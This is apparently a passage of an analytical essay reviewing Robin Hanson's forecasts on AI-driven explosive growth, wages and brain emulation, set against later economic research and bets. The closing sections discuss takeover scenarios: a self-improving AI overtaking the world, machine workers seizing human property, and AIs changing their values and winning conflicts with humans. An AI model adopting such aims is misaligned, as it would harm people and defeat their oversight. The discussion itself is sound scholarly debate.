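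Hanson's model therefore leaves out the effect Jones cares about most. That omission is why reserving some jobs for people lengthened Hanson's doubling time only from 18 months to 27. If *a* were below zero, a fixed set of human-only jobs would eventually limit growth to the pace of those jobs.

The table may understate what the other half can produce, though. Workers who lose their tasks can move to the ones machines can't do. If all of them moved and were equally good at the new work, output would at least double, even if the economy needs the two halves in fixed proportions. The limit on output also rises as fewer tasks remain. With *a* = −1, automating 99 per cent of tasks would allow output to grow a hundredfold.

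Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American data and simulated the future. Jones concludes, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In the version he presented, growth eventually takes off, but income per person is only 19 per cent above its old trend by 2060. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's talk at Princeton, puts the delay before growth takes off at 75 years.

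Jones and Hanson mostly disagree about how much tasks differ in how hard they are to automate. If most tasks are about equally hard, nearly all the weak links will disappear together, and the objection loses most of its force. If the last few per cent of tasks are much harder than the rest, growth has to wait until they are automated.

### The case for an explosion

Many economists and AI researchers think Jones is wrong about the delay. People can reuse an idea at no cost, so doubling the number of workers and factories should double output even without new ideas. The extra workers will also have more ideas, so output more than doubles. Machine workers would restore the loop from output to population that broke around 1880, and growth could become hyperbolic again. Hanson ruled this out in his main model by assuming that doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent.

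*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not be enough to cause it. This supports Hanson's choice of labour as the input that matters, provided the automation is complete.

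Automation may not need to be complete for growth to rise sharply. In a model that the research group Epoch AI described in June 2025, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of useful tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires AI to automate 50 to 70 per cent of them. These numbers look incompatible with Jones's, but much of the gap could come from how fast automation happens and where the displaced workers go. If machines took over 30 per cent of the work within two years and all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by about 43 per cent, or nearly 20 per cent a year. The same automation over twenty years would add less than 2 per cent a year.

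In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu defended the case for explosive growth. He argued that acceleration on this scale is "something of a historical norm", because farming and industry each brought much faster growth. He also noted that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up. Their growth shows that people can build and reorganize quickly, but those countries were copying existing technology. The other debater warned that a model becomes less trustworthy the further economists take it from the conditions it was built to explain.

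Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak, replies to him more directly, arguing that weak links made up of human labour will matter much less once machines can do that work too. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest path that Jones and Tonetti consider. However, land, raw materials and political decisions would still be scarce even with more machine workers.

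### Forecasts made in 2026

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, concede that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, and show that a textbook model with harmless-looking numbers can produce it. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. Over 15 years, annual growth of 4.7 per cent would make a country twice as rich, and 16.6 per cent would make it ten times as rich. An economy doubling every month would grow tenfold in a little over three months.

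In their view, double-digit growth requires five things together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to supply it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The last requirement looks too strict, because Hanson's model reaches 45 per cent with general technology improving only 1 per cent a year, provided computing keeps getting cheaper at its past rate. The first two requirements are harder to dismiss, and they are another form of the weak-link argument.

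Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three paths for the American economy to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. They also surveyed American adults, and the median answers fit the middle scenario, in which AI raises output by 8 per cent. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and both Korinek and Jones now work for Anthropic, which sells AI models and has an interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy. But the researchers publish their assumptions, and a range that includes almost no effect on growth does little to promote that belief.

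| Forecast or scenario | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas, baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5% | 14 to 18 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest path in 2040 | 13% | under 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario in 2030 | 15% | 5 years |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | at least 30% | under 3 years |
| Hanson's formal model | 45%, compounding continuously | 18 months |
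| Hanson's 2008 essay | more than 4,000-fold | a week to a month |

Most of these figures are for the United States, while Hanson wrote about the world, but the gap between them and his forecast is far too wide for that to matter. Some people in the AI industry expect faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to plan for the economy doubling during the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100 per cent a year. Even at that rate, the economy would take twelve times as long to double as it would if it doubled every month.

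Some of the people who disagree have bet on it. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports that three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked 60,000 dollars that American output per person will grow at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. An economy doubling every month would grow that much in about six days. Moll and one other person staked 240,000 dollars against them, so the bet on fast growth breaks even if its chance of winning is one in five. The bet therefore doesn't show that the three consider an explosion likely.

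*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Better AI may therefore do little to settle the disagreement until its effects appear in economic output.

So far those effects are small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes older than generative AI. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American output by only about 0.3 per cent, since the country imports most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom, he puts the total at 0.6 per cent. Both effects come from extra spending. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise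 productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable.

### Wages, owners and customers

In Hanson's model, wages rise for a long time before they collapse. Once machines can replace workers, a person can earn no more than what it costs to use a machine for the same work, so wages fall with the price of computing. If that price halves every two years, wages fall by about 97 per cent in a decade. Wages for work reserved for people still rise with the economy if people keep spending a fixed share of their income on it.

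Jones's account agrees with the first half of this story. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, and Jones argues that automating even 75 per cent of a job's tasks can raise the pay for the rest. When machines take over every task in a job, as self-driving cars may do to Uber drivers, pay falls. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. The wage collapse Hanson describes is therefore one possible outcome, and it requires machines to take over nearly all work.

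The Anthropic scenarios quantify how income is divided between workers and owners. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports total output in each scenario, and *程序员转行电工？* (葛, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives labour's share. Multiplying the two gives total labour income.

| Scenario for 2030 | US output, trillion dollars | Labour's share | Labour income, trillion dollars |
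|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33.6 | about 60% | 20.1 |
| Modest | 34.1 | 59.4% | 20.3 |
| Substantial | 36.3 | 56.1% | 20.4 |
| Extreme | 44.4 | 45.2% | 20.1 |

Workers as a group earn about the same in every case, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners, whose income in the extreme scenario is about 80 per cent higher than without AI. Human labour would no longer earn most income, as Hanson predicted, although total wages would not have fallen. The model leaves out robots that do physical work, so machines never take over a large share of tasks, a much larger share than in Hanson's scenario.

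Labour's share of American output has fallen modestly. In a talk reposted by the blog survival8 (2026), Jones said that labour had received about two-thirds of output for most of the last 75 years, and that its share had dropped by roughly 10 per cent over the past 25. Hanson expected labour's share to fall, but much of this decline came before modern AI, when AI could do very little paid work.

Martin Ford objected in 2009 that workers are also customers, and asked who would buy what machines make if machines took most wages away. Moll and Imas list the same problem. It can't arise in Hanson's model, because owners either consume their income or invest it in more machines, so every product has a buyer. Real owners might not invest if they expected too few customers later, and a sharp fall in wages could cause a slump. Ford's objection is therefore stronger against a smooth transition than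 against fast growth in the long run, when owners and the machine-building industry could together supply the demand. It is much weaker if ordinary people own shares in the new economy, or if governments redistribute some of the gains.

Economists disagree about how hard that redistribution would be. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, reports that restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations in the extreme scenario would take about 9 per cent of GDP, which Korinek and colleagues call unprecedented. Tabarrok is less worried, because young people can choose nursing over accounting, governments can move taxes from labour to consumption, and American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, while the economy was contracting. However, those benefits were temporary and were little more than a quarter of what the extreme scenario would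 need.

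## The forecast that brain emulation would come first

Hanson's theory of growth applies to any machine that can do most human jobs. His guess that copied brains would be the first such machines needs separate support, and the evidence since 2008 is mostly against it.

### Why copying looked easier

Engineers could copy a brain without working out how minds think, which they would have to do to design a mind. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the cell models might take longer than the scans and hardware, but he saw no reason why the missing models should be harder to build than those researchers had already built "after only a modest effort".

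Hanson cited two projects as signs of progress. Blue Brain, a joint effort by IBM and a Swiss university, finished modelling a column of rat cortex in December 2006, with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses (the connections between neurons). In 2004, a Stockholm University team had simulated 8 million neurons and 4 billion synapses and observed realistic behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 10,000 times as many as the larger simulation. Both teams built typical circuits from general knowledge of the cortex rather than copying an individual animal's brain. Their work showed that computers could run a lot of model neurons, but gave little evidence about whether anyone could scan a brain well enough to copy it.

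Hanson had less hope for the alternatives to brain emulation. Cyc might eventually contain enough knowledge to read everything people have written, and it would learn faster as its knowledge grew, but he called such a knowledge explosion "possible, though hardly inevitable". He did not expect it to happen soon, nor did he expect faster hardware alone to produce human-level AI soon.

The essay doesn't explain these doubts, but Hanson did in the terms of a later bet. He bet at even odds against Joshua Fox, who took the side of AI that is not closely based on brains. Hanson argued that nobody redesigns a city, a language or a legal code from scratch, because the old one contains too much detail that fits everything around it. The human mind is one of the most intricate systems of this kind, and the whole economy has adapted to it. He therefore expected machines that could copy the mind's details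 wholesale to have a large advantage.

The bet is settled when machines with at least human-level general intelligence control more computing power than ordinary people do, counting brains as computers. If emulation-based machines then control most of the machines' computing power, Fox pays Hanson whatever 3,000 dollars in a stock index fund has grown to; otherwise, Hanson pays Fox.

Hanson made a good point about inherited detail, but machines can inherit it without brain scans. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, pick up much of the detail of human language, law and software by learning from enormous quantities of human writing. Hanson and Fox agreed to judge the winning machines by whether they are closer to a copy of one brain's cell connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals. Language models are clearly closer to the algorithms, which is Fox's side.

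### Two to four centuries

Hanson also tried to estimate how long ordinary AI research would take. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, his old field, he asked people with twenty years' experience how far the field had come in that time. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that they roughly agreed with his own answer of 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. *The Age of Em* gives two to four centuries for half of AI's subfields to reach human level, and a broadly capable machine would need most of them.

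He went on collecting answers until 2017. These are some of them:

| Field | Who answered | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None noticeable |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None noticeable |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
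| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster in the last two to three years |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years |

Nobody knows how long the whole distance is, so these percentages are impressions. Dividing them into twenty years assumes the pace stays the same. An average over two decades also hides the recent acceleration that several of the later answers mention, from the years when neural networks were overtaking older methods. Kautz's 10 per cent implies about two centuries for language, but chatbots that could write fluently on almost any subject arrived six years after he gave it.

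The result also depends heavily on who answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same method to a 2016 survey of AI researchers and got an estimate of 36 years until human-level AI, or 2056. The estimate rose to 142 years when it included only researchers who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield, the kind of expert Hanson had asked. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents said progress was accelerating.

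Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reported that Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, while AI researchers estimated about 50 years.

### From the essay to *The Age of Em*

In the essay, emulation was Hanson's best guess about how machine intelligence would arrive. In *The Age of Em* it is the premise, and he spends the book working out what kind of society would follow. (An "em" is his word for an emulated mind.)

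The essay already described most of the book's main features, including subsistence wages, many copies of a few chosen people, fast minds taking over positions of authority, and rents that exclude most humans from the crowded machine cities. The book's ems are faster, living through thousands of years in one human year. Its humans live far from the em cities, most of them comfortably retired on their investments.

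In the essay, Hanson estimated that the economy would double every week to month if the next jump in growth resembled the last two. In the book, he uses one month as a working figure and adds an argument from manufacturing. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. But the book's economy must also reproduce computers, and chips are among the hardest things to make.

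Some readers complained that the book wasn't strange enough, because designed AI would arrive within hours of the first ems and make them obsolete. Hanson answered with his estimate that designed AI would take two to four centuries of research at past rates. Three centuries is twenty doublings of an economy that doubles every 15 years. If ems arrive halfway through, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months in an economy that doubles monthly. A typical em could fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so those ten months would feel like at least ten centuries. This argument depends on Hanson's estimate, and if designed AI comes first, the age of em may never happen.

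### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, published ten objections to the book on Econlib in June 2016. He called the forecast that the economy would double monthly its "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and argued that slow humans would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly.

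Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles held growth back for a long time then too, but people eventually overcame them. He also thought that a city or nation would have a strong incentive to remove its own obstacles if that might let it dominate the world. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks growth can never speed up again, but it gives no reason to expect a doubling time of one month rather than one year or five.

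Caplan also questioned what ems would be like. He asked why investors who can copy anyone wouldn't choose humble workaholics with hardly any private life, and why they wouldn't use pain or the threat of death to make the ems work. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson quotes him as saying that, if so, "at least 90% of Robin's details are wrong".

Hanson had the better argument about pain. Threats seem to work mainly for routine physical labour, and he compared ems to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. His position on docility had shifted. The essay had suggested that very docile minds might make up most of the machine population, but in his reply to Caplan he called extreme submission implausible and expected ems to be only somewhat more submissive than today's workers. He noted that men in America, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week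 between 1820 and 1850, and that historians still understand them by analogy with people today. But those men had not been selected by employers who could copy the most obedient worker a billion times.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

In late 2008, a few months after the essay appeared, Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that an AI good enough at AI research could improve itself repeatedly, so a single project might overtake the rest of the world within weeks or less. His favourite precedent was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain had enormous consequences.

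Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, with no single project leaving everyone else behind. Drawing on the essay's account of tractors and their thousands of parts, he argued that most innovations are small and that useful ones spread. A project with one brilliant idea would still depend on thousands of other people's ideas, so it would have to trade with the rest of the economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument in a live debate in 2011, and their collected exchanges fill more than 700 pages.

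Yudkowsky has since claimed that history went more his way than Hanson's. He has a point about method, because one general technique, training large neural networks, has replaced many specialised ones. But several companies now sell models of similar ability, which is closer to Hanson's picture. The main question remains open, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI that can improve itself without human help. Hanson was still confident years later, putting the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below 1 per cent in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*.

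### The two routes since 2024

Brain mapping has made progress. In 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025, the MICrONS project followed with a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

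In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working simulation from the fly's wiring and used it to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties because a wiring map doesn't record how individual cells behave. So Hanson was right that cell models could take longer than scans. His forecast of affordable scans and hardware "in a few decades" could still come true, but work on a fly and a tiny piece of mouse brain is far from emulating a person who can do a job.

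Trained neural networks are already doing paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best system at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

The same models still do some kinds of work badly. Epoch AI tested six recent models that month on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. Emulation could still overtake AI if progress on such weaknesses stalled for decades, but the freelance results show no sign of a stall.

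### What Hanson expects now

Hanson has become less definite about the date and speed of the next jump. In 2008 he forecast that the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and every month or faster soon afterwards. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 summary of his position, in which the transition starts "sometime in the next few centuries" and lasts about a decade, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster".

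In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from about ten years after the book, Hanson says ems are "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", but he still sees a substantial chance that they will be the first to reach human level. He also defends the book on the much weaker ground that a scenario with even a 1 per cent chance deserves one in every hundred books about the future. In March 2026 he gave a talk at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico, again called *The Age of EM*.

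Hanson has a second bet, against the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, on whether ems will come before "de novo" AGI, meaning human-level AI built from scratch. By autumn 2024, 71 forecasters had answered Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and they gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance. They also gave him a 1 per cent chance of winning a separate bet that GPT language models would earn less than a billion dollars from customers before 2025. Forecasters gave Caplan an 88 per cent chance of winning his bet that world product would not rise more than 30 per cent above its previous peak in any year before 2043.

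Hanson's larger change of mind is about population. Because birth rates are falling, he now expects the world's population to peak and then shrink, and the economy to shrink with it. He used to mock science fiction in which technology barely advances for centuries, but in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he concedes that "the joke is on me". He argues in *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate* that an economy at half its peak size would produce at most half as many innovations a year.

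He works out how much innovation is left in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. Suppose that innovation is proportional to output, and that the economy doubles every D years until the peak and then halves every H years forever. The endless decline still yields a finite total output. An economy that had kept growing would produce the same total in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and H at 60 years, which corresponds to 1.48 children per woman. That makes T about 43 years. With 30 years of growth before the peak, the world has about 73 years' worth of innovation left, and other fertility rates give 58 to 92. After that comes a pause of perhaps several centuries, unless machines replace the missing people first. He thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI in time.

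These figures are hard to reconcile with the essay, whose date of 2075 assumed six more doublings of the economy after 2008. At 23.9 years per doubling, the economy would double only about two and a half to four times in 58 to 92 years, and growth since 2008 adds less than one doubling. By Hanson's later estimate, innovation would therefore nearly stop before the industrial era reached the 16 doublings that the essay's date required. The pause also depends on AI staying below human level for most of this century, which looks much less likely after the past year's results on freelance work.

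### Which social predictions survive without ems

Hanson chose brain emulations partly because they are easier to predict than other AI. Economists and psychologists know a lot about people, and a copied person would still be a person. Much of the essay's detail depends on its machines being copies of people. They fall in love, gossip, commit crimes and mostly can't afford children, and other kinds of cheap, capable AI wouldn't necessarily do any of this.

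The predictions that rely only on cheap copying hold up better. Hanson wrote that firms would train a few machines intensely and then make many copies of the best, and AI companies already work this way. He expected investors to get obedient workers by choosing docile people to scan. Developers now try to train AIs to be obedient instead, with imperfect results. His warning about wages also applies to AIs that aren't ems. In *AI is Acceleration*, he writes that once AIs of any kind can replace almost all human labour, wages should fall to what an AI needs to subsist. He advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs.

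He also argued in 2008 that only "global and draconian enforcement" could keep cheap robots out of the economy, because the profits would create a black market. That argument applies at least as well to software that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. His discussion of slavery is harder to apply to AI that isn't an emulation. He expected machine workers to be illegal residents, slaves, tenants or debtors, depending on local politics, but these categories matter morally only if the machines have interests of their own. An em would have a strong claim to having interests because it would think and behave like the person it came from, but it is much less clear whether other AI would have them.

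The essay's most reassuring claim is that robots "well-integrated into our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us." Hanson reasoned that short people don't plot to murder tall ones because the two groups trade, make friends and marry, whereas most wars are between separate nations and ethnic groups. This is too optimistic even for humans. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda were neighbours and often relatives by marriage, but that did not prevent the 1994 genocide. An AI that is not a copy of a person would also lack most of the social ties the argument relies on.

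In *The Age of Em*, Hanson put more weight on institutions. Ems might leave humans alone because both would depend on the same courts, banks and property rights, much as workers today don't rob pensioners. The argument could apply to other AI only if the AI has something to lose when those institutions fail. Caplan found it weak even for ems, because they would live so fast. If each em generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a human year, the yearly risk would be about 40 per cent. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which might last only a year or two.

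Hanson now offers even less reassurance. In *AI is Acceleration*, he describes AIs as humanity's descendants and expects them to change their values and win most conflicts with their human ancestors, as descendants always have. Preventing this, he writes, would require "unprecedented powers over descendants". AIs could win these conflicts without killing the losers.
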